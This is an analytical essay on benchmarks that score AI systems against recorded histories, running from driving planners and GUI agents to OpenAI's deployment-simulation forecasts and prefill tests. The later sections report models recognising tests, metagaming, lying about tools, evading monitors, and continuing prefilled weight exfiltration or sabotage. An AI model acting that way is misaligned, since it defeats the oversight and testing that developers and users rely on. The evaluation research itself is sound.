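| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based plans and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with learned changes to the later part of the plan | 84 | 92 |

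Excluding PDM-Hybrid, the rank correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores is −0.77. PDM-Open has the best open-loop score even though it gets no information about other vehicles. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver but stayed safely on the road, so it scored low in open loop and high in closed loop. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors accumulated once it was driving, and the car left the road.

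Compounding errors are only part of the explanation. The simulator steers by the first two seconds of each plan, while the open-loop score covers all eight. PDM-Hybrid changes PDM-Closed's plan only after the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as it does under PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. When Dauner and colleagues let the learned part change the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58. The 2023 nuPlan competition, which an early version of PDM-Hybrid won, ranked entries by the average of the open-loop score and two closed-loop scores. On the 1,118 scenarios, PDM-Hybrid's change raises this average from 76 to 90 without changing how the car drives.

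The closed-loop scores also have weaknesses. The simulated cars follow IDM too, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, warns that this may favour IDM as a planner. This advantage can't explain much of the gap, because IDM still scored 76 and PDM-Open 50 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. PDM-Closed may benefit from choosing its plans with a scoring rule much like the benchmark's. A planner that output the human driver's exact path scored only 80 among reacting cars, partly because the simulator didn't follow the path precisely.

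Despite this evidence, *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) still describes open-loop training and testing against recorded human driving as common.

### Adding constructed states around the recorded path

A compromise is to keep the recording and add states that the tested system might have reached. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called pseudo-simulation, which is the basis of the NAVSIM v2 benchmark. Pseudo-simulation has two stages of four seconds each.

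In stage one, the planner receives a real recorded view and produces a four-second plan. A simple simulation carries out the plan among cars that react to it and records where the planner's car ends up. The score depends on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, so the planner doesn't have to copy the human driver. The planner also isn't penalized for any rule violation that the human committed in the same scene.

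Stage two uses views that the researchers generated before testing any planner. They chose positions around the point the human driver had reached after four seconds. These were spaced every half metre up to two metres to either side, and every five metres along the road within the distance a car could have covered. The researchers gave each position a plausible heading and recent motion, and rendered the camera images from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. The planner makes a new four-second plan from each position.

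Most of these positions are irrelevant to any particular planner, so the method weights them by their closeness to where the planner was heading. If x̂ is the endpoint of the planner's first plan and xᵢ is a constructed starting position, the weight is

$$w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with σ² = 0.1 by default. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose three positions lie 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 metres from the endpoint, with distances in the formula also in metres. They receive about 67%, 32% and 1% of the weight. The final score is the stage-one score multiplied by the weighted average of the stage-two scores.

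Unlike importance weights, these weights are not ratios of probabilities, so the result does not estimate a failure rate. The scaling also hides poor coverage, because the nearest constructed position gets nearly all the weight even when the planner was heading for a point far from all of them. The stage-one score may catch the worst of these cases, such as a plan that leaves the road.

Cao and colleagues compared pseudo-simulation with eight-second closed-loop simulations in nuPlan. Across 83 planners, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89. Stage one alone achieved 0.83, while nuPlan's open-loop score and the average distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. Most of the improvement therefore came from judging the plan by its consequences instead of its similarity to the human's path, and the constructed states added a smaller gain. Pseudo-simulation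 required 13 plans per scenario, compared with 80 in the closed-loop simulation, but preparing each scene took one to two hours of computing.

The figure of 0.89 may be slightly too high, because the researchers compared several weightings and ways of combining the stages and kept ones that produced high correlations. The comparison also did not test the rendered images, because its planners received the exact positions of other road users. In a separate check of the images, a camera-based planner called LTF scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered images of the same views, so rendering alone had little effect. It scored 44.2 from the displaced positions.

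That drop is evidence of poor recovery, but harder starting positions may explain some of it. On the NAVSIM v2 leaderboard in March 2026, the lane-keeping score of DrivoR, one of the best planners, fell from 94.8 in stage one to 56.0 in stage two. A car that starts two metres to one side may lose points for lane-keeping even while it is returning to its lane. All these comparisons used another simulator as the reference, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the scores predict driving on real roads.

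### Human answers in the conversation history

In a conversation, the recorded path is the history of earlier questions and answers. The question-answering benchmark QuAC consists of conversations in which one person asks about a passage they cannot see and another answers from it. The usual test gives a model each recorded question along with the earlier questions and the human's answers to them, called the gold history. This history contains the right answer to the previous question even if the model answered that question wrongly.

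In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) had people hold 1,446 conversations with four models about 100 passages and judge the models' answers. They compared the results with two automatic tests that measure word overlap with recorded human answers. One test kept the human answers in the conversation history (the "gold history"), and the other used the model's own answers instead.

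| Model | Gold history, overlap | Own answers, overlap | Live conversations, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |

GraphFlow scored higher than BERT with gold history, but lower in live conversations and in the automatic test that used the models' own answers. The gap of 1.6 percentage points in live conversations is not conclusive, since its standard error is about 0.9 points even if every question is treated as independent. The large drop in GraphFlow's score without gold history is clearer evidence that the human answers had raised its score.

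The reversal also shows that a model's answers affect which questions people ask it next. BERT often replied that it couldn't answer, which gave people little to follow up, and 35% of the questions they asked it had no answer in the passage, compared with 21% for GraphFlow. BERT recognised 95% of its unanswerable questions and GraphFlow 73%, but GraphFlow was right on 83% of its answerable questions and BERT on only 76%. With GraphFlow's mix of questions and the same accuracy on each kind, BERT would have been right about 80% of the time, slightly less often than GraphFlow. BERT's lead therefore depends on the questions its own answers prompted, an effect that no fixed list of questions can reproduce.

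Putting the model's own answers into the history can also make the recorded questions meaningless. Li and colleagues checked 100 such conversations with ExCorD and found that 23% of the recorded questions no longer made sense. In one conversation, the recorded answer named a band's first song and the next question was "How did it fare?" If the model has replied that it cannot answer, "it" refers to nothing. Automatically replacing such pronouns with names helped a little. But when the researchers compared two models passage by passage, every automatic test agreed with the human judgements less than 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

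These models are much weaker than current language models, so the size of the effects may have changed. Tests in which a new model writes the next reply in a recorded chat still have the same basic problem, which is that another speaker wrote the history.

### Agents that use websites and phones

Agents that operate websites or phone apps by clicking and typing also have recorded benchmarks. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) describes the usual scoring for one of them, Mind2Web. The agent receives the recorded history at each step, and the step counts as correct only if the agent chooses the right element and the right operation. A task counts as completed only if every step is correct.

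*Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) points out two faults in stepwise scores. Errors don't accumulate, which makes agents look better than they are, and other valid routes count as mistakes, which makes them look worse. For example, an agent that opens a settings page through the search box fails the step if the person in the recording used the menu. With ten steps and a 10% chance of a mismatch at each, only about 35% of tasks would count as completed, even if every mismatch were a harmless alternative. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same models consistently did better in live tests than in recorded ones, and suggests this is because they had more room to explore and recover from errors.

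The way recorded steps are prepared can also make them easier. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) tests agents on sections of web pages that always contain the correct element, and gives them up to 64 elements to choose from. On a live website, an agent might first have to scroll to find the element. The paper also reports results on live websites.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) gives the most direct comparison, reporting the share of recorded steps that each of six models gets right and each model's success rate on live phone tasks.

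| Model | Correct recorded steps | Completed live tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 56.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 67.0% |

Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking had the lowest stepwise score but completed four times as many live tasks as Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct. Across the six models, the stepwise score accounted for 48% of the variance in live success, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.66. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least this well about 9% of the time.

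Semi-online tests keep the recorded screens but put the model's own earlier outputs into its history. For the same six models, this raised the share of explained variance to 62% and the rank correlation to 0.77. *UI-S1* (2025) reports a share of 93% for its own semi-online score. The two scores are not identical, and each paper tested the score it uses, so judging how well the approach works would require an independent comparison on more models.

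*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) notes that live success rates are also incomplete, because they show whether an agent finished a task but not how reliably it carried it out. An agent that recovers from five wrong clicks gets the same score as one that makes none.

### Is a correct ranking enough?

A developer who only wants to find the best of several systems might accept all this and still prefer open-loop scoring. The absolute scores don't matter if they put the systems in the right order. The published correlations allow a rough test of this defence. If both scores are approximately normally distributed across systems and their correlation is r, the probability that the open-loop score puts two randomly chosen systems in the right order is

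$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Open-loop score | Correlation with closed-loop result | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Squared steering error, front camera | 0.39 | 63% |
| Correct recorded steps, phone agents | 0.69 | 74% |
| Squared steering error, three cameras | 0.77 | 78% |
| Semi-online steps, phone agents | 0.79 | 79% |
| Driving plan, stage one only | 0.83 | 81% |
| Driving plan, both stages | 0.89 | 85% |

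For the phone agents, we can compare the formula with the actual counts. Scoring the recorded steps ranks 11 of the 15 pairs correctly (73%), and scoring the semi-online steps ranks 12 correctly (80%).

A score that orders 80% of pairs correctly is good enough to discard the weakest of 50 candidates. It is less useful for choosing between the last two, because that percentage is an average over all pairs, including many that are easy to tell apart. The 83 planners in the pseudo-simulation study, for example, included very simple ones that kept their speed or acceleration constant. When two systems drive almost equally well, the chance of ranking them correctly is closer to 50%.

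The correlations also apply only to systems like those compared. In nuPlan, the open-loop score is most misleading when used to compare a learned planner with a rule-based one. It can stop predicting closed-loop performance once developers optimise for it, as PDM-Hybrid shows.

Before relying on an open-loop ranking, a developer should therefore test a sample of systems both open-loop and closed-loop. The sample should include the kinds of system under consideration and several that are close in quality. If the two rankings agree, the developer can use open-loop scores to shortlist systems and closed-loop tests to choose among them. The recorded path should also include some recoveries from mistakes, since such test data doubled the correlation for steering.

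Even a perfect ranking of systems does not show how often each one fails. An operator choosing whether to use either of the two systems with 99% stepwise accuracy needs to know that one would spend 37 of its 100 steps off the path and the other would spend 2. Stepwise accuracy is the right measure when the system will also be used one decision at a time. If a program suggests the next click and a person corrects every wrong suggestion before continuing, the program's mistakes do not change what comes next, and a 1% error rate means about one correction per 100 steps.

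## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A company that wants to replace the model behind its chatbot usually has a large record of past conversations. It can have the new model write the next reply in each conversation and count the bad replies. As in open-loop scoring, each reply is a single decision that doesn't affect what comes next. But the company wants to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, rather than check whether its replies match its predecessor's. OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with how several GPT-5 models behaved after release.

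### The five steps

Call the new model X and the model already in use Y.

1. The evaluator draws user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. For each one, the evaluator keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discards the rest.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
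4. The evaluator fixes a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour and has a language model apply it to the replies. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After X's release, the evaluator applies the same instructions to its real conversations and compares the rates.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for replies by model X to conversation prefixes from model Y. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answers people who were talking to GPT-5.2. The method uses r(X → Y), the rate of some misbehaviour in the replies, as its forecast of r(X), the rate of that misbehaviour after X's release.

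Y wrote all the earlier assistant turns in the prefix. X might have refused a request that Y granted, and the user would then have written something else. Some of these turns are therefore off-policy for X, and so are some of the situations they lead to. This doesn't happen when the drawn message is the first in its conversation, because the prefix then contains no assistant turns. An evaluator can also insert off-policy turns deliberately.

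### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. It included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, false claims about tools and invented facts.

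OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results for 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of three releases. The logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are about a hundred times more common than others, and these differences mostly persist from one model to the next. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a log-scale correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates. The old rates for GPT-5.2 have a correlation of 0.87, so assuming no change would have been about as accurate by this measure. The table shows rates for six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

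| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues' main statistical test compared the simulation's forecasts with a "no change" forecast. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the number of cases they later counted. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and they found no evidence that it forecasts better overall (p = 0.66).

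The simulation had a smaller error than a "no change" forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This split favours the simulation, because a "no change" forecast is wrong by at least that factor in every category of the first group. A developer also can't make the split before release, when it would be useful.

OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes over three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%). Over all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives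 the 92% without mentioning that it covers only large changes.

Three of the misses by Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the test showed a tie each time, which counted as a miss. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right on nine of ten large changes and Challenging Prompts on seven, and over all changes the scores were 17 and 16 out of 24. Most of the simulation's lead thus comes from a category in which models no longer failed the older test. That is a real advantage of fresh conversations, but the extremism forecasts are based on very few cases, since a forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to two or three flagged replies in 200,000.

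The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method. The p-value for the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts in estimating GPT-5.4's rates was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 with the new ones and 0.047 after the corrections. They don't treat the final figure as confirmation.

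The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

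Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is also the audit's one success. When the researchers later simulated that release with conversations from GPT-5, they found the behaviour. A replay can therefore reveal a habit that the earlier model didn't have, but this is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

### Errors from the prefixes and from the environment

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations with X differ from their conversations with Y, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well. This gives three rates: r(5.4 → 5.2), r(5.4 → 5.4) and the actual rate r(5.4). They are related by

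$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right is the prefix error, because its two rates use the same model and simulated environment and differ only in the source of the conversations. The second factor is the environment error, because the model answers its own conversations in both the simulation and the real product.

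Suppose the three rates are 30, 10 and 40 per 100,000. The prefixes then triple the rate and the environment cuts it to a quarter, so the forecast is three quarters of the true rate. Because the two errors partly cancel, the forecast is closer to the true rate than it would be with either error alone.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this difference.

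Removing personal information can distort the replay too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, reports a possible rise in fabricated facts but warns that the removal may have caused false alarms. It calls the whole method "still experimental". Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's replayed and real replies and found that the replay estimates were sometimes considerably biased. This comparison needs only the model already in use, so a developer can always make it before a release and distrust the estimates for categories where the replayed and real rates differ.

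The factor of 2.5 is encouraging for testing a model on conversations from a closely related model. It reflects every difference between the two sets of prefixes, including which model wrote the assistant turns, how users reacted to them and what people were asking about at the time. Timing alone may explain part of it. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions also contributed to the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing prefixes from the most recent weeks.

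However, the result is an average over short and long conversations. Suppose the misbehaviour rate is initially the same for all prefixes, 10% of them are long, and another model's turns double the rate in the long ones. The overall rate then rises by only 10%, so the effect barely shows in the comparison. An evaluator interested in long conversations should calculate the prefix error separately for them.

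GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also come from the same developer and series, so turns written by one are probably fairly typical of the other. The result doesn't show that a new model would behave normally after turns by a very different model, such as one that grants requests the new model would refuse. Williams and colleagues likewise warn against applying it to models with major new abilities.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

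Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, note that it has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Real conversations should contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones.

Williams and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

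| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

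The simulation is much closer to real use than the other tests are, but two of its rates are still clearly lower than the real ones. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors make models suspicious and are more common in real use than in a simulation without simulated tools.

The three measures can give different results. The copy of GPT-5.2 classified nearly all the mathematics problems as tests, presumably because they look like exam questions, but the model's reasoning rarely mentioned graders while it was solving them. Almost all of the 26.8% for scheming tests comes from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 44%. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model never mentioned being in an alignment test.

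This experiment replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations (5.2 → 5.2), so it shows that the simulated environment doesn't look like a test to the model, but not whether a model detects that a different model wrote its earlier turns. The longer prefixes used to forecast a new release always contain such turns, so the same measurements with GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations (5.4 → 5.2) would have been more relevant.

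### Agents and simulated tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the recording. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

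The simulating model could see the original recording, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and a database of earlier tool calls and their results. It also had read-only access to network services. To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated continuation in 11.6% of cases when the simulating model had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

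A score near 50% can also mean that the judge is too weak to detect a difference that a stronger model might find. The original recording helps least when the new model takes a very different route from the old one, because the recording then contains no similar calls to copy. This is a problem because a new kind of failure may well begin with an unusual route.

OpenAI used this version before releasing GPT-5.5, with prefixes from GPT-5.4 and an unfinished version of GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 system card reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but nearly all the cases were minor. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, level 3 cases made up 0.01% for both models, and there were no level 4 cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation with more than 54,000 Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for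 more serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't access ChatGPT's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

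The models that wrote the assistant turns in WildChat are much older and weaker than GPT-5, so this is a harder test of foreign prefixes than 5.4 → 5.2. The moderate loss of accuracy suggests that such turns matter little in ordinary chats. But in about two thirds of the sample, the user wrote only one or two messages, so most prefixes contained at most one assistant turn.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, which is enough to tell common problems from rare ones. Errors were far larger in the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools, because WildChat contains little agentic work.

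Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the grader had no access to it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6 to 4.0. Most of the increase came from one category, hiding uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. The agreement does not show that either ranking predicts behaviour in use, because nobody outside the other companies knows their models' actual rates. Another limitation is that an OpenAI model judged its competitors.

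### What a replay can miss

A simulation with 200,000 replies can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 replies, the limit OpenAI gives for its experiments. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Importance sampling and related methods could measure rarer failures, but only if those failures can happen on the available prefixes. If the new model can manage a bank account and the old one couldn't, no old conversation will contain a request to move money.

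Because the new model writes only one reply, the replay also misses effects that build up gradually. A slightly more flattering model might make users dependent on it over 20 turns, even if none of its replies to another model's conversations looks alarming. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments, but the forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three. Gradual drift could explain only part of this gap, because it would count as prefix error, which was at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category.

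The check after release can also miss the grader's errors, because the same grader judges the simulated and the real replies. If it overlooks half the lies in both, the forecast and the measured rate will agree, but both will be half the true rate. For misaligned behaviour, the grader relies partly on what the model writes in its reasoning. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to.

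All the evidence on deployment simulation comes from OpenAI and concerns its own models, and as of October 2026 no outside group appears to have published a replication. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiment without ChatGPT's private conversations, but any company that switches its chatbot to a new model could run the same comparison on its own records if its users have agreed. If the two models came from different developers, the company could also measure how much larger the prefix error is between models less alike than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

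## Writing actions into a model's own past turns

An evaluator can write a model's past turns, rather than replay turns from an earlier model, so that the history shows the tested model doing something it would seldom do. A prefill is text that an evaluator places in a model's own turn as if the model had written it. The method works because a language model receives the whole conversation as text, with markers showing which turns are the user's and which are its own, and whoever assembles that text chooses what each turn contains.

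Suppose a coding agent starts to sabotage its work once in a million tasks, which is too rare for plain sampling. If the evaluator writes the first act of sabotage into the agent's history, every run helps measure how likely the agent is to continue, which determines how much damage one lapse does. If the agent takes another harmful step with probability c after each one, and otherwise stops for good, the expected number of further harmful steps is c/(1 − c), which is 9 if c is 0.9 and about 0.1 if c is 0.1.

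### Continuation tests

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, using 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying a model's weights to an outside server, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts and revised them until Claude Sonnet 4 judged them realistic. The evaluator cuts each transcript just before one of the later harmful messages and gives the tested model everything up to that point, along with the same tools. The model writes one reply, and a grader decides whether it continues the misconduct and whether it openly acknowledges the earlier actions.

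GPT-5.2 did not continue in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in 58%. A model's release date predicted its result better than its size did. Far fewer replies acknowledged the misconduct. Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often, in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in less than 10%. A model can therefore pass the test by returning to the user's task without telling the user that anything is wrong. The test may also be too lenient because it grades a single reply, so an agent that takes one harmless step before resuming the sabotage would count as having stopped.

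Developers report similar tests in their system cards. As Wang and colleagues recount, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 describes histories in which the model has begun to copy itself out of the company's control. When the model believed it had already started, it generally continued. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to the user, in this case a past instance of the model. More recently, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but slightly more susceptible to prefills.

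### Two readings of a refusal

A model that declines to continue the misconduct may have a sound disposition, and would then also stop if it had started the misconduct itself. Alternatively, it may have recognised that it did not write the history. It might then stop because it has no commitment to someone else's plan, or because a forged history suggests a test, which is a form of evaluation awareness. Neither reason would apply if the model had started the misconduct itself.

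To find out how often models recognise the forgery, Wang and colleagues asked the model, after its reply, whether it had generated the earlier assistant messages or someone had inserted them. The model could answer only "me" or "not me". Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the misaligned histories.

This figure has no false-positive control. For that, the researchers would have to show Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts of serious misconduct it had really committed and count how often it disowned them. Such transcripts are very hard to obtain, which is why evaluators prefill. If the model also disowned 88% of its own misconduct, its answers would give no information about who wrote the history.

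*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model claims authorship of a text less often the further the text is from the model's usual assistant character, with a correlation of −0.88 between the claim rate and a measure of that distance. An account of stealing weights is presumably far from that character whoever wrote it, so a model's denial that it wrote the account may partly reflect how out of character the text is.

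Even if every "not me" were true recognition, the two totals would not show how the model behaves when it accepts the history as its own. Suppose a model refuses to continue in 90 of 100 runs and disowns the history in 88. In the 12 runs where it accepts the history, it may have refused anywhere from 2 to 12 times, so its refusal rate in those runs could be anything from 17% to 100%. The evaluator can narrow this range by counting refusals separately for runs where the model accepted the history and runs where it disowned it.

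### Low-stakes questions with stable answers

Wang and colleagues therefore ran their main experiment on questions where nothing is at stake and the model's genuine answers are easy to collect. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions about everyday preferences, such as mountains or beaches, and 1,527 remained after duplicates were removed. GPT-5 also rephrased each question in seven ways. The researchers kept a question for a given model only if the model made the same choice all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 passed this filter on 652 questions, whereas a model choosing at random would pass on one in 64, or about 24 questions.

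A stable answer gives the evaluator something to contradict. If a model always prefers indie games to blockbusters, it would hardly have written a turn that argues for blockbusters. The researchers inserted three kinds of text:

- **Thinking.** The model's reasoning leans towards one option and breaks off in the middle of a sentence. Closed models don't accept insertions into their private reasoning, so for them the text went into a visible block marked as thinking.
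- **The start of an answer.** About 25 words commit to one option, again breaking off mid-sentence.
- **An earlier turn.** The history contains a complete answer in favour of one option, after which the user asks for one final answer.

Some insertions argued for the option the model preferred and others for the opposite one. In the main experiment, the tested model had written the inserted text itself when told to argue for the given option. The text was off-policy because the model would not have argued that way without the instruction.

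The researchers measured resistance and detection. Resistance means the model's final position differs from the one in the inserted text. Detection means the model answers "not me" when later asked whether any of its earlier content was inserted. The model had to answer immediately, without reasoning. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the insertion opposed its preference.

| Insertion | Detected | Detected but not resisted | Resisted but not detected |
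|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of an answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Claude Opus 4.5 never answered "not me" about a conversation that nobody had altered, so a general habit of disowning text does not explain its detection rates of 9% to 35%. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers asked. The model detected 95% of the thinking insertions when it could reason before answering. When the question did not mention prefill attacks, it detected fewer insertions of every kind.

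When the researchers inserted the start of an answer, Claude Opus 4.5 usually went along with it even if it later disowned it, perhaps because it had to complete a sentence that already committed it to one side. When they put the answer in an earlier turn, the model could begin a new response, and it often changed its answer without disowning the old one.

Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the thinking insertions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost no insertions of any kind. Across all eight models, detection accuracy had almost no correlation with resistance (0.08), so an evaluator can't substitute one for the other.

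### Style and preference

Wang and colleagues then had four other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument. This separates the effect of a foreign style from that of a foreign opinion. They report the effects as odds ratios, where the odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

For Claude Opus 4.5, a foreign style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 34%. An opposing preference multiplied them by only 1.7. But an opposing preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, which would raise a rate of 2% to about 40%, while style made hardly any difference. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception because its detection depended on preference and not on style.

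The effect of preference on resistance partly follows from how resistance is measured. A model that ignored its earlier turns and always gave its usual answer would resist every insertion that opposes its preference and none that agrees with it, without recognising any of them as insertions. High resistance to opposing insertions may therefore show only that the model has firm preferences.

A further test supports this, using 331 questions on ethics and alignment, such as whether the model would make a particular statement about seeking power. For thinking insertions, Claude Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% on the everyday questions to 87% on these. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on altered and unaltered conversations, fell from 67% to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. When it objected to the inserted text, it typically called the question leading or said that it had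 overthought its earlier answer. It almost never said that someone else had written the text.

This is the study's best evidence that a refusal to continue can come from the model's disposition. But the insertions were short and the model only had to state an opinion, so the result may not apply to an agent halfway through a theft.

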